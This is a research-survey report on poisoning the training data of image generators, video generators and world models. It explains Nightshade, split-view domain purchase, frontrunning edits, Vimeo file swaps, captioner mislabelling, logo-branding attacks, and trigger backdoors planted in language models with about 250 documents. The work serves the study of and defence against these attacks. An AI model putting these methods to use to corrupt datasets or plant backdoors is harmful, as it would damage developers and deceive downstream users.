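# Data poisoning of image generators and video world models

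## How these models learn from data, and how the data can be tampered with

Data poisoning means altering or adding training samples so that ordinary training produces a model that behaves as an attacker wants. Most of the older research concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into labelled categories. Generative models widened the problem because they learn from collections too large to check by hand. This report covers text-to-image generators, which draw a picture from a written prompt; text-to-video generators, which produce a clip; and world models, which predict how a scene will change, often in response to the action of a robot or a car.

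### Learning to remove noise

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. *BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on video generators, describes the standard training procedure.

Take one captioned picture. An encoder first compresses it into a smaller array of numbers, the latent code $z_0$, because working on every pixel would cost too much. The training program then picks a step $t$ at random and mixes the code with random noise $\epsilon$:

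$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near one to near zero as $t$ grows, so an early step leaves the picture almost intact and the last step leaves almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy code, the step number and the caption $c$, which a text encoder $\mathcal{T}$ has turned into numbers. It has to guess which noise went in. The loss is the squared gap between the true noise and the guess, averaged over pictures, captions, noise and steps:

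$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\ \mathcal{T}(c),\ t\big) \right\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce this number. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

No term in this loss measures whether the caption is true. If a caption reads "dog" and the picture shows a cat, the network lowers its loss on that sample by steering towards cats whenever the text contains "dog". Correctly captioned pictures of dogs have the opposite effect, and what the finished model draws depends on which effect is stronger. A poisoning attack therefore doesn't need a flaw in the training algorithm.

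Video models use the same loss as image generators, but their latent code has a dimension for frames as well as height, width and channels. A face must remain the same face from one frame to the next, so the network has to share information across frames. It may do so through temporal attention, which lets the features of one frame draw on those of others, or through pseudo-3D convolution, which adds filtering along the time axis to filtering within each frame. Some developers add new temporal layers to an existing image generator and train those, while others train the spatial and temporal layers together on a mixture of clips and stills. In both cases, the model learns motion from the same samples and by the same rule as it learns appearance, so a clip in which every frame looks normal can still teach it something false about how things move.

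### Learning to predict what happens next

A world model, in the minimal definition of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, represents the current state of an environment and predicts how it changes under candidate actions. In symbols,

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state now (often together with a summary of earlier ones), $a_t$ the action and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ the predicted next state. One training record, called a transition, holds a state, an action and the state that in fact followed. From many transitions the model acquires its learned dynamics, the rule by which it gets from one state to the next.

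Designs differ in what they use as a state. PlaNet and the Dreamer series compress each camera image into a compact internal description and predict the next description, without any need to draw the scene. Dreamer's method has also worked on physical robots. Other world models predict the video itself. Genie generates interactive environments from visual data, and Vista takes camera images, road layouts and actions and produces future traffic scenes. Many of the video type are diffusion models with additional inputs. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When World Models Dream Wrong*, write the loss for driving models almost exactly as above, except that the network also receives physical conditions such as a lane-level map and boxes marking the position, size and heading of nearby vehicles. (Guo and colleagues attacked those inputs in a finished model, which is tampering at run time and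 not poisoning, since no training sample changes.)

A planner uses a world model to chain predictions, feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. It compares the resulting futures, known as rollouts, and picks the action whose future looks best. Liu and colleagues point out that small corruptions can compound along such a chain. They describe poisoning in this setting as aiming to make a hazardous lane change score well, or an object appear graspable when the grip is unsafe, rather than to produce a wrong label. A car can then do the wrong thing even if its camera works and its planner is sound, because the world model predicted a false future.

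### From scratch, continued, fine-tuned

The effect of a poisoned sample depends partly on when it is used in training. Training from scratch starts with random parameters and runs through the whole dataset, which is expensive. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a poisoning attack of that name on image generators, puts the cost of training the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, at 150,000 hours of processor time, or $600,000. Developers therefore often continue training an existing model on newly collected data. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were all made this way from earlier versions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set, usually for a narrower purpose such as a house style or a particular task.

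A hundred poisoned samples make up about 0.00002% of a collection of 600 million images, but 1% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000. A poisoning rate, the share of a training set that is poisoned, therefore means little unless one knows which set it refers to. But poison in a base model affects more people, because it reaches everybody who uses or builds on that model rather than only the users of one fine-tuned copy.

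### What poisoning can aim at

The crudest aim is general degradation, which means making the model worse at everything. Prompt-specific poisoning corrupts what a generator produces for one concept in ordinary prompts, so that "a dog running in snow" yields a cat. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns in training but shows only when the attacker's chosen trigger appears in the input, such as an odd word in a prompt, an object in view of a robot's camera or a control signal.

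These attacks differ in how soon anyone notices them. People type "dog" every day, so they will quickly notice if a generator draws cats instead. A backdoored model can pass every quality test until someone supplies the trigger, and Wang and colleagues list good performance on clean prompts as one of their attack's goals.

Published estimates of how much training data an attacker must poison vary widely. For classifiers, Shan and colleagues cite earlier findings of more than 5% of the training set for a backdoor and more than 20% for indiscriminate damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, cite rates as low as 0.001% for certain backdoors and targeted errors. The low figure comes from models trained on uncurated web data, where attackers don't have to get suspicious samples past a human annotator. None of these figures can be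 applied to a video generator or world model without new experiments.

Poisoned samples are either dirty-label or clean-label. In a dirty-label sample, the caption visibly does not match the image or clip, as with the cat captioned "dog". In a clean-label sample, the caption and content look consistent to a person, and the harm comes from details that the model picks up but a person misses. Older work on classifiers used "clean-label" slightly differently, for attacks in which the attacker had no control over the labels. Dirty-label samples are easy to make, but anyone who compares the caption with the content can find them. Clean-label samples take more skill to make and are not caught by that comparison.

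### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker posts samples online and waits for someone to collect them. Shan and colleagues assumed roughly this kind of attacker, who can add a small number of image-text pairs to the training set and can use an open-source generator to prepare them, but has no access to the target model's training or deployment.

An attacker who can write to a fine-tuning set is much better placed. The attacker knows the poisoned samples will be used, has far fewer clean samples to outweigh, and may be able to change existing records as well as add new ones. In a world model's data, for example, the attacker could edit the recorded action in a transition and leave the camera footage unchanged.

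The strongest attacker controls the training itself. Wang and colleagues describe a customer who downloads a pre-trained video generator but lacks the computing power to fine-tune it, and so hands the job to an unverified third party. The customer then checks the returned model only with standard measures of video quality. The third party controls every training pair, the mix of clean and poisoned pairs, and the length of training. Some earlier backdoor attacks on image generators went further and, as Shan and colleagues note, changed the denoising steps or the training loss, which poisoned data alone cannot do.

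Showing that an attack works with one degree of control over the training data does not show that it would work with less. Wang and colleagues plant their backdoor through poisoned text-video pairs, but their experiments do not show that anyone able to upload clips could do the same. Someone who uploads clips cannot decide what share of the training set they will form, cannot stop a filter from dropping them and often cannot choose the captions. An attack that works for an uploader would also work for whoever runs the training, since that person can do everything an uploader can.

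### How samples get in

Training data is most open to tampering when it is scraped from the web. The makers of large image datasets collect pictures along with the text that web pages attach to them. In 2023, Shan and colleagues found that these makers typically removed only samples whose captions were missing or failed an automated check that they matched the image. Anyone with a website can post samples for scrapers to find, though the scrapers may not collect them.

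Outsiders have fewer ways to tamper with driving and robot data than with web data. A company or laboratory records its own vehicles and machines, so an outsider has to contribute demonstrations, break into the storage or get help from an insider. These datasets are also far smaller than web collections. The nuScenes driving dataset, which Guo and colleagues used, has 700 training videos of about 20 seconds each, so seven altered videos would make up 1% of the training set. World models also learn from maps, captions, simulator traces and preference data, according to Liu and colleagues, and each of these has its own supplier.

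Anyone who buys a dataset or uses a shared one also gets any tampered data that its collectors let in. A checksum can show that the files did not change in transit, but not that they were clean when they were sent.

Many of the largest datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images or videos. Maintainers don't distribute the files themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, a standard source for image generators, consisted of five billion such entries. The content at an address can change between the day the maintainer makes the list and the day a user downloads from it.

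### Expired domains and timed edits

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit that gap. Hundreds of earlier papers had simply assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini and colleagues described two methods for doing so and estimated the cost.

Split-view poisoning targets datasets distributed as lists of links. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and serve any file from the old addresses, which the list still pairs with the original captions. Researchers looked up every domain in ten image datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. Older lists were more exposed. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.29% in the English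 part of LAION-5B. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images, because some had expired during the nearly year-long collection.

This kind of attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To see whether anyone was still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, answered every image request with an error message and logged who made the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

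They also tested whether the attack would do damage even though someone who buys a domain cannot change the captions. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a CLIP model, which scores how well a picture fits a text. The model misclassified a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time. When the goal was to have a chosen image classed as unsafe, the success rate was above 90%. The work shows that an attacker can cheaply get poisoned images into the data and change how one type of model behaves, but it did not directly test what an image generator trained on the same data would draw.

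The other method, frontrunning, targets datasets built from periodic copies of pages that anyone can edit. Volunteers usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely end up in training data. However, Wikipedia's official copies started on fixed dates and went through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when the copying program would reach a given article. An edit made just before then stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live page. Using edit histories and making no edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English Wikipedia's articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. The estimates ignore rate limits and bans, which would probably stop an attacker long before reaching those totals.

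The team checked whether anyone had done this by searching two image lists for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only suspicious case they found turned out to be a speculator showing advertisements.

Some of these weaknesses are now less severe. The researchers proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and six of the datasets adopted the idea. Checking these hashes catches every altered image, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, an early list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprint, probably mostly because site owners had resized or re-encoded the rest. A strict check would therefore discard more of the surviving images than it kept. Looser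 fingerprints that tolerate small changes do not solve the problem, because an attacker can craft an image to match one. For Wikipedia, holding a copy back for a day before release would let volunteers catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

### Do these routes reach video datasets?

Large video datasets also circulate as links. Chen, Chao and colleagues (2024) built *Panda-70M*, one of the best known, by cutting 3.8 million long videos into 70.8 million clips. They distribute it as tables listing the data, along with code for downloading it. For the largest, *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) extracted 1.3 billion video addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The link-only versions in LAION's *Dataset Versions* contain addresses and metadata but no footage. Carlini and colleagues tested only image and text datasets,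 so what follows is based on how the video platforms work, not on an experiment.

Buying expired domains looks close to useless for poisoning video datasets, because their lists link to a few large platforms, while image lists link to millions of small websites, any of which may lapse. Panda-70M draws its videos from an earlier dataset, HD-VILA-100M, which came from YouTube, and 97.1% of the videos that Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded were also on YouTube. About 40% of the downloads they attempted failed, but an attacker can't take over a dead link by buying the domain while the platform is still running.

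Platforms differ in how far they let an uploader change the content behind a live link. A YouTube owner cannot swap one video for another, because every new upload gets a new address, according to YouTube's *Replace or delete your video*. But an owner can cut pieces out of a video without changing its address, according to YouTube's *Trim your videos*. Unedited videos with more than 100,000 views generally cannot be trimmed. Cutting adds no new footage, but it shifts everything after the cut to an earlier time. If a dataset identifies its clips by start and end times, the captions for later clips would be paired with the wrong footage. This gives an attacker limited control, because the clips can only contain footage that was already in the video.

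Vimeo does let owners replace a video's file without changing its address, so an owner could carry out split-view poisoning without buying anything. Vimeo supplied 0.9% of the videos that Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded, or about 720,000 of 80 million. That share is ninety times the 0.01% of the image lists that could be bought for $60, but it overstates what an attacker could control, because the videos belong to many separate account holders and there is no market for them. An attacker would need to have uploaded listed videos already, or to take over the accounts of people who had. Research institutions can also get the downloaded files from LAION-BVD's makers, and later swaps don't affect anyone who trains on that fixed copy.

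Timed edits have no close counterpart for video. They depend on pages that anyone can edit and a predictable copying schedule. But only the uploader can alter a video, and each user of a list of video links chooses when to download.

The remaining route is to upload poisoned clips before the dataset's makers collect them. Hochlehnert and colleagues applied no safety filter of their own during collection, reasoning that the platforms already moderate harmful content. But such moderation targets violence or abuse, which a clean-label clip need not contain. Several other video datasets, including Koala-36M and VAST-27M, draw on HD-VILA-100M, as Panda-70M does, so one poisoned source video could end up in all of them.

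Automatic captioning is the main obstacle for an attacker who uploads poisoned videos. In both Panda-70M and LAION-BVD, models generated the captions from the footage, so a clip of a cat will most likely get a caption about a cat, whatever the uploader wanted. Some of the captioning models for Panda-70M also took the video's description and subtitles as input, which gives the uploader a little influence. Otherwise, the attacker has to either fool the captioning model into writing a caption that doesn't match the footage or hide the poison in the clip itself.

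## Prompt-specific poisoning of image generators

Shan and colleagues showed that poisoning an image generator can take far fewer samples than the millions researchers had expected, given the size of the training collections. Their attack, Nightshade (preprint 2023, conference paper 2024), corrupts one concept at a time. A generator learns what dogs look like mainly from pictures whose captions mention dogs, so a poisoned "dog" sample competes almost only with those pictures.

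### How few pictures each concept has

Shan and colleagues called this weakness concept sparsity. They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned images that developers often use to train generators. They treated each noun in the captions as a concept and counted how often it occurred. Over 92% of the concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000. A model also learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy", so they counted again with closely related words included. Even then, more than 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the images.

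Caption counts also overstate how many images correctly show a concept. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) checked images whose captions named a particular person or art style and found that, on average, only 60% showed that person or style.

The same work estimates how many pictures a generator needs to learn something new. Training a separate model for every possible number of pictures would have cost millions of dollars, so Verma and colleagues instead compared concepts that appeared in the existing training data with different frequencies. They chose 400 concepts in each of four groups (celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles) and had three versions of Stable Diffusion draw 1,000 pictures of each. They then scored how closely the results resembled the training pictures, sorted the concepts from rare to common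 and looked for where the scores jumped. The jump occurred at between 200 and 600 training pictures, depending on the group and the model.

That estimate assumes that one painter's style is about as easy to learn as another's. It also applies to teaching a model something new, while a poisoner has to replace something the model may already know well. But it shows that a few hundred pictures can clearly affect a model trained on billions.

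### Mislabelled pictures

The simplest version of the attack uses dirty-label samples, which pair captions that mention the target concept, such as "dog", with pictures of an unrelated destination concept, such as "cat". Shan and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 of these pairs could corrupt a concept. The attack also worked on SDXL, the newest version of Stable Diffusion at the time. The researchers judged success with a CLIP-based classifier and by asking people what the generated pictures showed.

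Besides being easy to spot, these samples are inefficient. A caption from the web might read "a dog beside a red car on the beach", so part of the sample's effect is on what the model learns about "car" and "beach". Cat photographs from the web differ in breed, pose, lighting and background, so they don't train the model to replace dogs with a consistent image.

### How Nightshade makes its samples

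Nightshade's poisoned samples are designed to survive inspection and to work in small numbers. Shan and colleagues wanted both properties because they proposed Nightshade as a last resort for artists whose work companies scrape even when asked not to.

The attacker starts with ordinary captioned pictures of the target concept, such as "dog", and keeps those whose captions are mostly about it. To select them, the attacker uses a text encoder to turn each caption and the word "dog" alone into lists of numbers, then compares the lists. The closer a caption is to the word, the more the sample's effect is concentrated on that word.

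Next, the attacker generates pictures of the destination concept, called anchor images, by giving an existing image generator one short, plain prompt. A short prompt tends to produce typical, similar-looking cats, while a web search returns a wider variety.

The last step changes each dog picture slightly so that the generator's image encoder describes it in almost the same way as a cat. If $x_t$ is the original dog picture that goes with caption $t$, and $x_a$ is an anchor image, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that solves

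$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\| F(x_t+\delta)-F(x_a) \big\|_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad |\delta| < p$$

Here $F$ is the encoder that extracts a picture's features. The vertical bars around $\delta$ denote how visible the change is to people, and $p$ is the most the attacker will allow. A larger $p$ brings the features closer to the cat's but makes the change easier to see.

The generator trains on the encoder's compressed code, and after this change the code for the dog picture is close to the code for a cat. The generator therefore receives the word "dog" with something very like a cat, as it would from a mislabelled picture. A person sees a dog with a caption about a dog, so the sample is clean-label, but some automated filters can still find such samples.

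Shan and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to the consistency of its samples. A model learns something about dogs from every clean dog picture, but it also learns about the particular lawn, sofa or angle in each one, and many of the resulting adjustments to the network partly cancel out. Nightshade's samples have focused captions and similar anchors, so their adjustments mostly add up.

### What happened in four models

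Shan and colleagues tested the attack on four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images and further trained three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 images. They targeted 121 concepts, including everyday objects and art styles. The attack success rate is the share of generated pictures that the classifier, or a person in a separate test, identified as the destination concept.

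With 50 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. About 100 were enough to attack all four models successfully, less than a fifth of the number the mislabelling attack needed. With 200, the success rate was above 84%.

The researchers also examined Stable Diffusion 2's cross-attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that the network associates with a given word. Before poisoning, the map for "hat" outlined a hat and the map for "handbag" a handbag. After 200 poisoned samples for each word, the maps outlined the destination concepts instead, a banana for "hat" and a fork for "handbag". The poison had therefore changed what the network associates with each word.

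An attacker often won't know which model will train on the samples. Nightshade adjusts each picture to suit a particular encoder, so it might not work on a model with a different one. Shan and colleagues tested this by making samples with each of the four models and using them against the others. With 200 samples, the success rate fell but stayed above 72%, and samples made with SDXL transferred best. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for the encoders of later generators.

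The damage also survived further training, with the attack still succeeding 84% of the time after another 200,000 clean images. Those images were selected at random, so if a concept appears in 0.04% of images, only about 80 of them would have shown the model a correct example. A developer who knew which concept was poisoned could add thousands of correct pictures of it, which would be a much harder test for the attack.

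Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, question the quality of the corrupted pictures. In their examples, a model poisoned with Nightshade drew one particular cat whatever else the prompt contained. A prompt for a dog playing in a pool produced the cat without the pool. When they used a variety of cat pictures as targets instead, the clean pictures outweighed them, and the model either kept drawing dogs or produced poor images. This supports the idea that the attack depends on consistency. It also suggests a drawback that a classifier would miss if it only had to recognise a cat, since it would count the same cat as a success every time. However, Jang and colleagues describe Nightshade as using a single fixed target, whereas Shan and colleagues generated a separate anchor for each sample. Jang and colleagues also give only example pictures for this comparison, without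 success rates, so it is unclear how far the problem affects the original method.

### A number of samples or a share of the data?

The risk to a developer depends on whether an attacker must supply a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed share of the training data. If the number is fixed, bigger datasets give no protection. Experiments on image generators seem at first to support both answers.

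If a concept appears in 0.04% of images, an update of 100,000 images contains about 40 clean pictures of it. An attacker who adds 100 poisoned images supplies only 0.1% of the update but 71% of its examples of that concept. A generator that exactly reproduced the proportions in the update would draw the wrong thing 71% of the time. For rare concepts, the fact that poisoned images outnumber clean ones could therefore explain much of Nightshade's success on the three existing models. More surprisingly, such a small update can override what the base model had already learned, perhaps from 240,000 correct pictures.

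Shan and colleagues trained generators from scratch with increasing amounts of clean pictures related to the target concept, and recorded how many poisoned samples it took to keep the attack's success rate above 90%. This number rose linearly and averaged about 2% of the related clean data. Outnumbering therefore cannot explain the attack's success, since there were about 50 clean pictures for each poisoned one. A generator that reproduced these proportions exactly would follow the poisoned samples only about 2% of the time.

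A rough calculation shows how consistency could make up the difference. Suppose each poisoned sample pushes the model's idea of "dog" towards "cat" by an amount $a$, while each clean picture pushes it back by an average amount $b$. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean samples, the poison wins when

$$n_p\,a > n_c\,b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n_p > \frac{b}{a}\,n_c$$

The required number of samples then grows in proportion to the clean data, as the experiment found. A threshold of 2% means that one poisoned sample has about 50 times the influence of an average clean one. Real training is not this simple, and part of that factor comes from including pictures of related concepts in the clean total, since they are less relevant to the exact word under attack.

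The figure of 100 samples therefore applies to updates of existing models. If the 2% rule held for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 4,800 samples for a concept with 240,000 clean pictures, and more if pictures of related concepts count too. But this estimate extrapolates far from a result on a much smaller model. There is little other evidence, since *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes current poisoning attacks on text-to-image models as mainly limited to fine-tuning. The rule doesn't carry over to small updates either, because 2% of 40 pictures is less than one sample, which would hardly undo what the base model has already learned.

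Language models appear to behave differently. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a certain string of characters. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

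Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. On the curve they fitted to the results, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in the smallest set and about 20 in the largest. If the number had grown in proportion to the dataset, the largest set would have needed about 1,700. They caution that other curves would fit the data, but dataset size had only a weak effect in any case.

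The contrast probably depends more on the triggers than on whether the data is text or images. Souly and colleagues used triggers that ordinary text almost never contains, such as a made-up string or three odd Latin words, so adding clean text gives the model no examples of what should follow the trigger. When the trigger is an ordinary word such as "dog", every clean dog picture contradicts a poisoned one.

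A detail of the fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation. The clean examples most similar to the poison were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, and Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of these and poisoned examples. When they made the dataset a hundred times larger, they added only harmless instructions, which had little to do with the planted behaviour. The experiment shows that unrelated clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but it didn't test what would happen if the most similar clean examples also increased a hundredfold.

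Carlini and colleagues' experiment on a CLIP model can be read in the same way. In that experiment, 1,000 altered images out of 400 million were often enough to make the model misclassify one particular image. A large dataset may contain very little that would correct a mistake about a single image.

The share of poisoned data does matter for general degradation. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much worse poisoned language models became at predicting clean text, and found that the damage grew roughly as a power of the share of poisoned text. This would be expected if a general attack competes with all the clean data, rather than only with the few clean examples of a rare concept.

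Clean data doesn't always weaken an attack, however. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two small language models on 600 poisoned examples, meant to give them a particular persona, and varying amounts of clean data. With up to 1,000 clean examples, the persona appeared at most 8.3% of the time in tests with the name Michael. With 20,000, it appeared 71.9% of the time in one model and 77.3% in the other. This happened only when the clean data was of the same kind as the poison, not when it consisted of general instructions. It's unclear whether anything similar happens in image generators, but the result suggests that developers can't assume adding clean samples will always make a dataset safer.

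### Branding without a target word

Jang and colleagues' own attack tests these ideas on images. They wanted to make a generator add a company's logo to pictures whatever the user asked for, so the attack has no secret trigger or target concept. They used software to edit the logo into existing pictures where it looked natural, for instance as a print on a bag, and left the captions unchanged. Human reviewers rarely noticed the edits.

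The attack relies on a fine-tuned model's tendency to reproduce an object that recurs in its training pictures, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Jang and colleagues first showed this with a toy. They fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of the same toy in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then put the toy into every picture they generated, including "a cozy campfire scene". This is understandable because the training loss covers everything in a picture. If no word in the caption explains a recurring object, the network can lower its loss by predicting the object whatever the caption says.

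For the main tests, they fine-tuned SDXL on 3,000 Midjourney-generated pictures, then counted how many of 100 new pictures contained the logo. They also tried two narrower versions. In one, they added the phrase "4K, high quality" only to the captions of pictures with the logo. In the other, they put the logo only into pictures of backpacks and asked the model for backpacks. The backpack version amounts to prompt-specific poisoning, because people use the word "backpack" in ordinary prompts. The table gives the share of generated pictures with the logo.

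| Share of training pictures with the logo | No target word | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

Without a target word, the share of generated pictures containing the logo was roughly proportional to the share of poisoned pictures in the dataset, at a little under half. Poisoning a quarter of the dataset put the logo in only one in ten generated pictures, because all the clean pictures were competing with the poison. With the added phrase, poisoning 5% of the dataset worked as well as poisoning all of it had without the phrase. Every caption containing the phrase belonged to a poisoned picture, so no clean pictures competed with the poison for that phrase.

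At 1%, the bottom of the range, about 30 pictures carried the phrase, and the logo appeared only 6.5% of the time, even though there were still no clean captions containing the phrase. The poisoned share of a phrase's captions therefore doesn't determine success on its own. An attacker apparently needs enough samples for the model to learn the association and to outweigh any clean data that contradicts it. Choosing a rare word makes it easy to outweigh the clean data, but doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to teach the association.

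These percentages come from small fine-tuning sets in which the attacker controlled a large part of the data. That much control is realistic in the situation Jang and colleagues had in mind, where an attacker publishes a ready-made dataset for hobbyists to download. It is much less realistic for someone posting pictures on the web. The poison can also spread from one model to another. When they trained a second model on pictures generated by a poisoned one, it drew the logo too.

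### Newer generators and automatic captions

Silent Branding puts a real, visible logo into the picture, so it doesn't depend on a particular encoder. Jang and colleagues also tested it on FLUX, a 2024 generator with a different architecture from Stable Diffusion's. The logo appeared in 23.9% of FLUX's pictures after training on the Midjourney set and in 33.9% after training on a set of 78 tarot cards. For SDXL, the figures were 45.0% and 39.7%. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these numbers, since their resolutions and architectures differ. The results show that a newer and more capable generator can be poisoned in the same way. In the paper's examples, the logo was clearer and blended in more naturally with FLUX.

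A change in how developers prepare their data may matter more for Nightshade than a change of generator. The method assumes that the attacker's captions will reach the model. But many developers now use models to caption everything they collect, as the makers of large video datasets do, which discards the attacker's captions. A captioning model might also respond to the hidden cat features and write "cat", in which case the generator would learn nothing false from the sample.

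But an attacker can also target the captioning model. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, altered pictures so that they looked normal to people but led a captioning model to describe something else. The developer's software then pairs a picture of one thing with a caption about another. This revives the old mislabelling attack, but the attacker never has to post a wrong caption. The alterations fooled commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft more than 73% of the time, even though the researchers had no access to the underlying models. The team included Shan and other members of the Nightshade group.

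A poisoner can also choose a harmful destination concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, poisoned generators so that harmless prompts, such as "a photo of a cat", produced unsafe images. Most earlier work on unsafe images had studied users who write manipulative prompts, but here the user does nothing wrong and has no reason to expect an unsafe image. The attack also affected prompts that the researchers had not targeted, which makes it easier to notice.

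Some newer systems use unified autoregressive models instead of relying on diffusion for everything. These models handle text and pictures in a single network and produce both piece by piece, as a language model produces words. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) describes poisoning their training data with two kinds of pairs. One kind matches a prompt containing a trigger with a picture containing a logo or symbol, and the other matches that picture with text, such as praise for a brand or a harmful link. The same poisoned dataset can affect both the pictures and the text the model produces. This attack is a backdoor because it uses a trigger, and it doesn't show how many samples it would take to corrupt an ordinary word such as "dog" in a model of this type.

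## How the damage spreads beyond the targeted prompt

The text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called a text embedding, which the generator takes as input. Words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Training on poisoned "dog" samples also changes how the generator responds to nearby embeddings, including the one for "puppy". The generator then starts to draw cats for "puppy" too, even if no poisoned caption mentioned puppies.

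Shan and colleagues measured how far the damage spreads. They computed the distance between the embedding of each poisoned concept and the embeddings of 2,000 concepts, then recorded how often prompts for each of the 2,000 produced images of the attacker's destination concept.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 samples | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
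| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) count two concepts as unrelated if they are more than 4.8 apart, a cut-off based on the distances between synonyms. The poison affects concepts well beyond that distance, and adding samples extends its range. Beyond a distance of 9, where most concepts lie, tripling the number of samples makes almost no difference, so much of the remaining 5% may be ordinary classifier error.

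Poisoning one prompt can also damage related prompts that share no words with it. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed on "a dragon", "a castle in the Lord of the Rings" and "a painting by Michael Whelan", an illustrator known for fantasy book covers. This is probably because such names and subjects often appear together in captions. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by blocking the poisoned phrase or replacing it with a synonym.

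Separate attacks can also combine in a single image. Shan and colleagues poisoned one model with two sets of 100 samples, one that made "dog" produce cats and another that made "fantasy art" produce impressionism. A prompt containing both terms produced a cat in an impressionist style. Two attackers could therefore both succeed on the same model without coordinating.

### Hundreds of poisoned concepts

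With enough separate attacks, the model also fails on prompts that nobody targeted. Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random, added 100 poisoned samples for each and trained SDXL on the result. They evaluated it with two standard scores, an alignment score for how well a picture fits its prompt and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones. For comparison, they also scored the 2017 generator AttnGAN and a program that outputs random noise. The last column assumes an update of 100,000 images.

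| Model | Poisoned concepts | Alignment (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Poisoned share of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0% |
| SDXL | 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 10% |
| SDXL | 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 25% |
| SDXL | 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 50% |
| AttnGAN | – | 0.26 | 35.5 | – |
| Random noise | – | 0.20 | 49.4 | – |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL scored worse than a model several years older, and with 500 it was close to noise.

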